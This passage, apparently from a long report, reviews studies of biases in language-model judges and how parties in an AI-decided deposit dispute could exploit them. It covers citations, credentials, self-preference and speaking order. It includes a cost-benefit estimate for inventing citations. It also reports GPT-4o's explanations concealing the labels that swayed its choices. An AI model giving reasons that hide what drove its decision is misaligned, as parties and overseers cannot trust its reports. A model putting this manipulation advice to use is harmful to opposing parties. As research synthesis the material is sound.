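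Some of the verdicts counted as wrong are debatable. One question asked what link a paper by Andrew Wakefield had confirmed between vaccines and autism. The answer marked wrong described what that paper had reported, and the paper is real, though it was fraudulent and later retracted.

The same example shows that a judge can identify a bad source and still not discount it. When Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review its own verdict for authority bias, it noted that the paper was fraudulent but defended the verdict because the answer addressed the question. When these reviews failed, they typically failed this way. Adding a warning about citations to the original prompt worked better, raising Claude's accuracy to 90.6%.

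These results seem to conflict with AuthorityBench, where invented citations made several models more skeptical. This may be partly because the judges had to pick one of two answers and could not explain their choice. An uncited answer in casual language may have looked even less reliable than one with a doubtful source. A tribunal that forbids ties would also force its judge to choose, but it would ask for reasons. The deposit dispute might be worse in one respect, since its judge could not draw on its own knowledge of the facts, as these judges could.

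People also respond to citations they have not checked. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' preferences between answers from chatbots with web search. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the study's scale, and irrelevant ones raised it by 0.27. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers who compared answers to scientific questions clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Their expertise or greater care may explain the difference.

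Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared the SciArena voters with four judge models on 12,249 pairs of answers. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer draws evenly on many sources and low when it keeps citing the same few. They also controlled for the answers' length and content. The first row below gives the effect of one standard deviation more diversity on an answer's chance of winning, and the second gives the effect of one standard deviation more citations.

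| | Researchers | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −2.1 | Not significant | Not significant | −12.8 |

The judges rewarded varied sources about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did, although only the researchers could open the sources. Having more citations in total did not help an answer with any judge, and hurt it badly with Skywork, a model trained specifically to compare answers. These are correlations, so something else about the answers with varied sources may explain the judges' preference. Still, they fit Feuer and colleagues' result and suggest that a party would do better with a few different sources than with a long list.

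### Credentials and labels

Unlike a citation, a credential vouches for the speaker rather than a particular claim. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in math, law and medicine. Below each question, they added a line that said a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was right but gave no reasons.

Gemma 3 12B answered 46% of the law exam questions correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points when an undergraduate law student endorsed a wrong answer, and by about 40 points, to 6%, when a senior legal counsel did. When the counsel endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose to 98%. Higher ranks generally had more influence in the other models and subjects too, and the models often became more confident in their wrong answers.

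A model that gets fewer than half of the questions right can reasonably defer to a senior lawyer. In a dispute, though, each side chooses an expert who agrees with it, so a judge that follows the higher title would favor whichever side could hire the more senior person. The models in this study were small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Mammen and colleagues read the answers directly from the models' output probabilities, so the models did not write out any reasoning first.

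In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested how source labels affect pairwise comparisons. They gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a human expert and the second to an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. When they swapped only the labels, it chose the second answer, now labeled as the expert's, 56% of the time. On average, the answer with the expert label won 59% of the comparisons, 9 points above chance.

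GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the labels. They justified its choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness, so a party reading the reasons for a decision could not tell that a job title had influenced it. Ye and colleagues' judge, by contrast, did mention the citations as a strength. A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate of the labels' effect, and "unknown source" may have counted against an answer more than no label would have.

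In *Bias in the Loop*, a study of judges that compare computer code, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found a larger effect in one small model. They gave the judge pairs of one correct and one incorrect piece of code, with a note that described the first as following the recommendations of a standard expert handbook and the second as taking an "alternative, non-canonical approach". Averaged over both placements of the correct code, the note raised the share of verdicts for the first piece by about 19 points with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on each of three tasks. With Qwen3-4B, the effect ranged from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 2. Attributing the code to a well-known AI system instead of an anonymous one shifted Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts much less, by at most about 6 points.

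Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT model, but these are hard to trust. On the task of choosing the correct software test, the handbook note appeared to backfire, since GPT picked the right answer 77.5% of the time without a note and 69.3% of the time when the note endorsed that answer. For every combination of the 11 notes and three tasks, the change in GPT's overall accuracy equals the change in Qwen3-4B's to the second decimal place. Two separately measured models would not match in all 33 comparisons, so the GPT figures should not count as additional evidence until somebody has checked the data.

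In both studies, the label was part of the operator's prompt. A party can add such a label only in its own submission, where the judge has more reason to treat it as self-praise. But a tribunal could accidentally put one in its own prompt, for example if its template has a field for each side's representative and one side enters a law firm while the other leaves it blank.

The evidence on prestigious names alone is mixed. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models reviewed scientific papers under randomly assigned author names and institutions, and in every field they gave lower quality scores to papers attributed to less prestigious institutions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found almost no effect in a similar test of two models. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average score of 7.43 with no author names, 7.44 with prestigious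 authors and 7.38 with less prestigious ones. Prestige also did not affect how many errors the models found. Together with the flat results for journals in AuthorityBench, this suggests that a party gains little by choosing a more famous name for the same claim.

### What an invented citation can cost

Adding a citation or a job title takes a minute and requires no testing on the judge, but the effect is harder to predict than that of formatting. A party that knows it faces a judge like Gemma 4 26B might gain a lot from scholarly references, while a long list could hurt with a judge like GPT-4o-mini. The safest choice is to cite two or three different sources that are real and support the argument. A good advocate would do the same before an unbiased judge. For example, a merchant in a payment dispute would cite the rule that applies.

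Inventing citations is riskier than adding padding or bold type, because anyone can look the citations up. The other side has a strong incentive to check them, and software that checks each one automatically would make discovery very likely.

Courts punish the use of invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. Blaming the software is a poor defense, since lawyers are responsible for what they file. In the Quebec case, invented authorities were enough to undo a whole award.

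Suppose, as a rough estimate, that an invented citation raises the landlord's chance of winning from 50% to 70% if nobody notices it, and loses the case if somebody does. In the $1,200 dispute, the landlord gains $240 on average if the citation goes unnoticed and loses $600 on average if it is discovered. Inventing it pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 29%, or about 4% if discovery also brings a $5,000 fine. A private platform may have no power to fine anyone, so the 29% threshold is probably the better guide there.

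A real but irrelevant source is less risky for the landlord than an invented one, because anyone who looks it up will find that it exists. The tenant would have to obtain and read the book to show that it is irrelevant, which few people would do in a dispute over a carpet. The landlord can also claim that the relevance of a weak citation is a matter of opinion, but would have no innocent explanation for citing a study that was never written.

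False credentials are easy to expose where a public register exists, as it does for lawyers and many licensed trades. Citing a true credential doesn't carry the risk of exposure, but not everyone has one. The tenant can match the landlord's headings for free, but matching a certified inspector's report would require an inspection, which could cost a large part of the $1,200 at stake.

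## Favoring text written by the judge's own model family

A chatbot can draft or polish a submission for far less than an inspection costs, often for free. If a judge model favors text that resembles its own, a tenant who happens to use the tribunal's model has an advantage over a landlord who uses a different one or writes unaided.

A judge model that picks its own text may be right, so only undeserved favor counts as self-preference, or as family preference if a related model wrote the text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, are related models. A judge may also favor chatbot-written text over a person's, whichever company made the chatbot. Self-recognition is a model's ability to pick out its own text when asked, and a model could have this ability without favoring the text.

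How much a party needs to know about the judge depends on which of these preferences it has. If the judge favors machine-written text in general, the party can use any chatbot. If it favors text from its own model family, the party has to know which developer made it, and if it favors only its own text, the party has to know the exact model.

### How a good writer can look biased

Suppose two models, Strong and Weak, both write a submission for each of 100 disputes, and impartial readers prefer Strong's in 70 of them. Each model then judges all 100 pairs.

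| Judge | Judge picks its own text | Impartial readers pick that text | Self-preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| Weak | 40% | 30% | +10 points |

Weak has the larger bias, although the first column of figures alone would make Strong look biased and Weak look modest. Most of Strong's votes for itself are correct.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same pattern in real verdicts. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers 9,312 times, and no model judged its own text. The Qwen judge favored Qwen text by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi text. These results also reflect the quality of the answers, because Qwen wrote the best ones and Yi the worst. When the researchers compared different judges on the same text, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's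 answers 62.0% of its support, and the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, and the other judges gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favored their own family by 7.6 points, and the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

These figures may be too low because the judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and each of those pairs counted as a tie. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average preference was 21 points instead of 6.7, though those pairs are not a representative sample.

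### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation for self-preference is that models recognize their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people and two other models 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

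The researchers also labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. On the other set, the labels made no clear difference. The researchers did not compare the models' preferences with human judgments of the same summaries, so they could not show how much of the preference was undeserved.

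*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes that judges favor text that is familiar to them, and measures familiarity by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and perplexity is low when the words that actually appear had high probabilities. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probabilities.

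Wataoka and colleagues compared judge models with people on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Most of the judges favored low-perplexity answers, and four of the six favored them more than people did. Most also treated another author's answer about the same as their own when the perplexity was the same. This suggests that judges favor familiar text regardless of who wrote it, although the six judges were small models from 2023 and the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4.

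Newer results support part of this explanation. In Awuni and colleagues' data, text from the judge's own family had a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, but the rest remained statistically significant. Familiarity did not necessarily cause the 61% share, since something else could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge.

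Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found only a weak correlation between perplexity and preference, about −0.3 to −0.4, when judges compared answers in different languages. Perplexity therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

If familiarity is the main cause, a party can benefit from this bias by filing text that reads like the judge model's own writing, even if the judge does not recognize it as such.

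### Separating bias from poor judgment

Wataoka and colleagues also published an influential measure of the bias:

self-preference = share of cases where the judge picks its own answer when people did − share where it picks the other answer when people did

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, was its self-preference score, the highest of the eight models.

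This formula has the same weakness as Saito and colleagues' formula for length, and here the weakness is severe. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs. If they chose the worse answer by mistake in 7% of all pairs, about half of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a flawless judge would also score about 0.52. An error rate of 7% is quite plausible, since people agreed with one another only 81% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' tests. GPT-4 may have had a strong self-preference, but this score does not prove it.

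In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had three models from other families compare each pair of answers, and used the majority verdict as an independent standard of quality. In a check on 100 pairs, that verdict matched human choices 74% of the time. The paper measures a judge's bias as the rate at which it picks its own answers minus the rate at which the majority picks them. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The majority picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen did not favor its own answers.

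Small models scored far higher on this measure of bias than large ones, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at +41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B at only +2.1. But a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones will also score high. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners by coin toss, it will score +42 points without favoring its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this problem in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how often it voted for that answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from another model and measured again. If a judge votes for its own bad answer 50% of the time and for another model's bad answer 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

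| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, coding | 25.8% | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

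Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent bias. In the last row of the table, which uses one of Panickssery and colleagues' sets of articles, GPT-4 appears to have been less likely to vote for its own poor summaries than for other models' poor ones. That row is based on only 59 examples, but GPT-3.5 showed the same reversal, and so did both models on the second set of articles.

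The 10.4% figure does not mean self-preference is always small. The average seems to include judges that ended up below zero, which partly offset those well above zero. For Llama 3.3 70B on exam questions, more than a third of the apparent bias survived. The control may also remove some genuine family preference, because some of the replacement answers seem to have come from other models in the judge's family.

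The correction also reversed the pattern for model size. On exam questions, the corrected bias rose steadily from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Small judges apparently choose their own bad answers because they judge poorly. Large judges, which a tribunal would presumably use, have more of a real preference for their own answers.

### The most extreme figures

Two much-cited results show how widely published figures vary. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), chatbots judged one another's answers to a set of difficult questions called Arena-Hard. The researchers turned the verdicts into chess-style ratings and compared the rating each model gave itself with the average rating it got from the other judges. The difference ranged from −38% for GPT-4o, which rated itself below the others' average, to +90% for GLM-4-flash. On a second set of questions, it ranged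 from −21% to +56%.

The other judges' average is a rough control for quality, although it fails if most of those judges share a bias. The percentages describe ratings, so +90% does not mean GLM-4-flash was 90 percentage points more likely to pick its own text, and a party cannot convert these figures into a chance of winning.

In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four language models, without knowing the sources, compared definitions from five English dictionaries with definitions the same four models had written. Over 8,000 comparisons, the largest self-preference was +73.3 percentage points. The abstract mentions no independent rating of the definitions, so this figure could include real differences in quality and a general preference for machine-written text. The judges also chose the first definition 65.7% of the time.

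### Judges released in 2026

The most relevant recent measurements come from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models answered 620 medical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did.

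In a ranking of eight answers, each place higher means beating one more of the seven others, so the published ranks also show how often each answer beat its competitors.

| Model | Win rate of its answers when it judges | Win rate when the others judge | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 42.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | 17.7 |
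| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 13.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 |

Claude Opus 5 put its own answer ahead in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also put that answer ahead in 85.5%, so the high rate alone doesn't show strong self-preference. The 13.9-point difference is hard to interpret because rates cannot exceed 100%, which capped it at 14.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case of self-preference, because it ranked its own answers near the top while the other judges rated them average.

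The average difference is about 17 points. About an eighth of that arises because every other judge also ranks its own answer higher, which pushes the remaining answers down. There is no human standard yet because the physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. When the same models ranked simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

On a sample of 200 questions, the judges' self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, when they were told who wrote each answer. This is easier to explain if judges favor a familiar style than if they favor their own text because they know whose it is.

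Ansari and colleagues also report that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, but combined with the figure of 1.22, it implies that a judge ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher than unrelated judges did, and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher. If so, a party could use any recent model from the judge's developer and get most of the benefit of using the judge model itself.

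Other studies have found weaker family preferences or none. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots respond to children, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient toward responses from their own family, after the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that process images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge favored the related model, while GPT-4o had relatively little self-preference.

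*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked for family preference in judges' scores for answers by Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models. After subtracting the human scores and the average tendency of unrelated judges, it found no significant effect for any family. This result may differ from that of Ansari and colleagues partly because they used rankings instead of scores. In their data, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above nearly everything else but gave them lower scores than the other judges did.

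### When the writer can choose the model

A tenant considering a chatbot has to decide whether to use its prose or their own, as well as which chatbot to use. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the first choice by giving language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asking which item to recommend. A small group of people made the same choices without knowing who had written each description.

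| Item | Models choose the one GPT-4 described | People choose the one GPT-4 described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The instructions asked for the better item rather than the better description, much as a tribunal decides who should get the deposit regardless of who writes better. For products, the models and the people disagreed about which text helped the product. For papers and films, people also leaned toward GPT-4's version, so the models' preference may be partly justified.

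Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and the researchers call this part of the study preliminary. The human-written texts were careful work, and not easy for a chatbot to beat. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts.

Most of this preference is not self-preference, since other companies' models share it. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, lists the results for each judge. Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B chose the product with GPT-4's description at least 95% of the time, while GPT-4 itself did so 87% to 88% of the time. Large Llama and Qwen models chose it about 80% to 90% of the time. A seller would therefore have gained from using GPT-4 to write the description, even without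 knowing which of these models would judge.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied both choices with 2,245 real résumés written before chatbots were common. Several models wrote a new summary for each résumé, based on the rest of the document. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and picked the stronger one.

After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone and word choice, the five largest models still preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest preference. If those features were equal, it would pick its own summary over the applicant's about 91% of the time. These features are an imperfect substitute for quality, but the three models that the researchers also checked against human readers kept choosing their own summaries even where the readers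 preferred the applicant's.

The advantage mostly disappeared against text from other models. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 points over Llama's, equivalent to winning 56% to 58% of comparisons that would otherwise be even. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference. None of these differences was statistically significant when human readers' choices were the standard of quality. The large figures therefore probably reflect a general preference for machine-written text more than self-preference. No judge in the study compared an applicant's summary with one by a different model, which would have settled the question.

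Xu, Li and Jiang also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. The judge shortlisted four of ten résumés, five with the applicant's summary and five with a summary the judge had written. They report that résumés with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same wording for differences in percentage points, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear.

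### Whether polishing is enough

A party usually has a draft already and only wants to improve it. Xu, Li and Jiang also tested this case by asking each model to improve the clarity and wording of the applicant's own summary without changing the facts. Most judges still favored the version they had revised. The preference was generally smaller than for summaries written from scratch, but it exceeded 90 points for some models. The tenant could therefore write the four sentences about the carpet, have a chatbot revise them, and expect much of the advantage that a fully machine-written submission would have over unedited text.

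When the models compared revisions by different chatbots, the results were as mixed as before. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own revisions to GPT-4o's by about 23 points and to Llama's by 8.5 points, and Llama now also preferred its own revisions to GPT-4o's.

The last model to edit the text may matter most. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Rewriting had removed much of what made the judge's own text familiar. Editing by the judge's model should have the opposite effect, so a tenant who drafts with one chatbot could have the judge's model do the final edit, though none of these experiments tested that sequence.

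A chatbot that polishes the tenant's submission may drop a useful detail or add a false one, such as a date for the photographs, and the tenant is responsible for whatever the submission says. The style may also put off a human who reviews the draft award. In Laurito and colleagues' product test, people chose the item with GPT-4's description only 36% of the time.

### What it is worth to know the judge's model

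A party can gain favor with many model judges simply by writing with a chatbot, so it does not need to know which model the tribunal uses. The advantage over an opponent who writes unaided could be large, although results from product descriptions and résumés are only a rough guide to disputes.

A party could also benefit from writing its submission with the judge's own model, but it would need to know which model that is. It might learn the name from the tribunal's rules or from the company that supplies the software. If it knows the developer and the opponent uses an unrelated chatbot, Awuni and colleagues' results suggest a gain of about 7 points and Ansari and colleagues' about 17, or between $84 and $204 in the $1,200 dispute. A party guessing among four equally likely developers would gain a quarter of that on average, at most about $50.

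A party that knows which model is judging will not always do best by writing with the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own medical answers above only 56.8% of competing answers, while judges other than Claude Opus 5 ranked Opus's answers above 85.5%. A party facing a Gemini judge would therefore probably do better with Opus. Matching the judge looks more attractive with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the others. The model that writes the best medical answers may not be the best advocate, since models also differ in how well they argue a legal case.

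If a tribunal names the model it uses as a judge, both parties can easily polish their submissions with that model, and if both do, the advantage cancels out. Keeping the model secret would favor parties with many disputes, such as a landlord company, because they could still compare their results after using different chatbots and work out which one the judge favors.

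## Experiments in which two sides argue a case before a model

Most measurements of judge models' biases come from comparisons of chatbot answers, news summaries or résumés. A judge that favors text written by its own model in those tests may behave differently when two parties argue over $1,200, where it has to decide who is right and the side that is wrong may have written the better text.

When two chatbots answer the same question, both answers are meant to help the same person, and they often agree. A tenant and a landlord in a dispute contradict each other, and each has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's case. A judge that compares chatbot answers is never given such objections.

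The parties also share one set of facts. Leaving out an important fact makes a chatbot's answer worse, but a fact missing from the tenant's submission may still be in the lease or the landlord's submission. Completeness may therefore matter less in a dispute than Soumik's test with truncated answers suggested.

The biggest difference is probably the judge's task. A grader should mark down a clumsy answer, but a judge deciding a dispute should find for the side that is right, even if its submission is clumsy. Suttle and Lillis make the same distinction between a legal decision-maker and the judge of a debating contest. A judge model can also form a view from the facts before it reads either argument, and if that view is firm, length and polish are less likely to change the result.

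### Fifteen appeals that divided human judges

Suttle and Lillis ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. They took 15 appeals in which at least one human judge had dissented, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. They reduced every case to three paragraphs of facts and a statement of the legal question.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote five arguments of at most 300 words for each side of each case, then five more per side after reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This produced 1,200 arguments.

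In every trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. Suttle and Lillis prompted the judge to decide as a court in that country would, to think step by step, and to end with the name of the winning party. They ran 24,000 trials with 20 judge configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

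Each advocate argued both sides of each case, with sides assigned at random, so the merits evened out over many trials. If the arguments made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time.

These trials are simpler than the deposit dispute in two ways. The judge received the facts from a neutral summary, whereas the tenant and the landlord disagree about the burn itself. The advocates also hadn't read each other's arguments, so neither could reply to the other.

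Some cases that divided human judges were not close for the models. Without reading any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger of its two reasoning budgets gave its usual verdict 97% of the time. When it read arguments, it still significantly favored one party in 13 of the 15 cases. A lawyer may therefore consider a dispute even when the model deciding it clearly favors one side.

### What reversing the parties changed

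To measure the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows ten of the 20 configurations. The gain from the better place is again twice the difference between the first party's win share and 50%. The p-value is the chance that an unbiased judge would favor one place at least this much.

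| Judge | Winner changed | First party won | Better place | Gain in points | Published p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | Second | 29.4 | Below 0.001 |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 40.5% | Second | 19.0 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 25.9% | 40.5% | Second | 19.0 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 21.6% | 40.9% | Second | 18.2 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 31.0% | 57.8% | First | 15.6 | 0.021 |
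| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.1% | 56.9% | First | 13.8 | 0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | Second | 13.0 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% | First | 2.6 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | First | 2.6 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | First | 1.8 | 0.948 |

In a $1,200 dispute, going second instead of first would be worth about $156 to a party with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and about $353 with Mistral Small. The order hardly matters with GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

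GPT-5-nano's 58% flip rate is consistent with deciding by coin toss. Its flips went almost equally in both directions, so a party could not have used them to its advantage.

Suttle and Lillis count eight configurations with a statistically significant position bias, but their table supports only seven. These are the first six in the table above and Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking. The eighth on their list is Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced it in this test and has a p-value of 0.743.

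Claude Sonnet 4.5's position bias just misses statistical significance, but the published test is probably too cautious. It treats the two runs of each trial as independent, although most trials produce the same winner twice and so cannot show a position bias. The percentages imply that Claude changed its verdict in 21 of 116 trials, favoring whichever party came second in 18 of them and whichever came first in 3. An unbiased judge would produce a split that uneven about once in 700 attempts. However, the 116 trials come from only 15 cases, so a few unusual cases could account for the result. The bias is probably real, but 13 points is a rough estimate of its size.

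Order may not have caused all of the changed verdicts. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order adds to the judges' ordinary instability, because the flip rates are mostly well above the rates at which the judges departed from their usual verdict when they saw no arguments. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger budget, that rate was 8%. But two runs of the same prompt disagree when either one alone departs from the usual verdict, which could happen up to about 15% of the time. The 11% of Gemini's verdicts that changed after reversal could therefore be due to chance alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6%, far below the 18% that changed.

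Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second text here, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' news summaries, but by about 18 points instead of an apparent 79. The appeals prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may explain the smaller bias, although the texts were also very different.

These trials paired the most unequal advocates, so the order might matter more between two equally good submissions.

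### Replying last

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In one format, the two debaters wrote each round at the same time, and in the other, the second debater read the first one's latest argument before writing its own, as the respondent does in most real disputes.

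When the second debater could reply in this way, the judge favored it significantly in five of the six pairings of models. The second debater had an extra chance to attack, and nobody answered its last turn. Its text also came last on the page. Carro and colleagues could not test the effect of this position separately, because swapping the texts would have put replies before the arguments they answered. A landlord who responds to a tenant's claim would have both advantages unless the tribunal lets the tenant reply.

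The judge's own opinion still strongly influenced its decisions. In both formats, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time when different debaters argued the same question.

Here too, speaking order affects some judges more than others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), it affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge more than that of Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

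An earlier test on court records also found an advantage for the side whose evidence came last. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) gave six models the claims and lists of evidence from Chinese civil cases and had them predict the judgment. When both sides had submitted evidence, they put either the plaintiff's or the defendant's last. On average, the models predicted that the plaintiff would lose completely in 6.0% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 8.8% when the defendant's did.

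Most of that difference came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predicted that plaintiffs would lose 1.8% of cases when the defendant's evidence came first and 18.4% when the plaintiff's did. Plaintiffs actually lost 17.2% of these cases, so Claude badly underestimated defendants' chances when their evidence came first. GPT-4o's predicted loss rate hardly changed, and two small models trained on legal texts predicted a partial win almost every time, whatever the order. Liu and colleagues also found that the more the plaintiff's items of evidence outnumbered the defendant's, the more the models overestimated the plaintiff's chance of winning everything. These models are now old, and predicting what a court would do is not quite the same as deciding a case.

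Newer models still have this problem. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that judges that approve or block AI agents' actions often change their decisions when they receive the same evidence in a different order.

### A better advocate

For most of the judges Suttle and Lillis tested, the choice of drafting model mattered more than position. When the two most unequal advocates, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, faced each other, the stronger won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger won about 58% to 70% of trials on average. The effect was statistically significant for every judge.

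The table gives the figures for arguments written without help from the real lawyers. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the judge first decided a case without arguments and then read only an argument by GPT-5.1 for the losing party. For that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Changed its verdict after a one-sided argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
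| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 82% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 73% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger budget | 67% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% |

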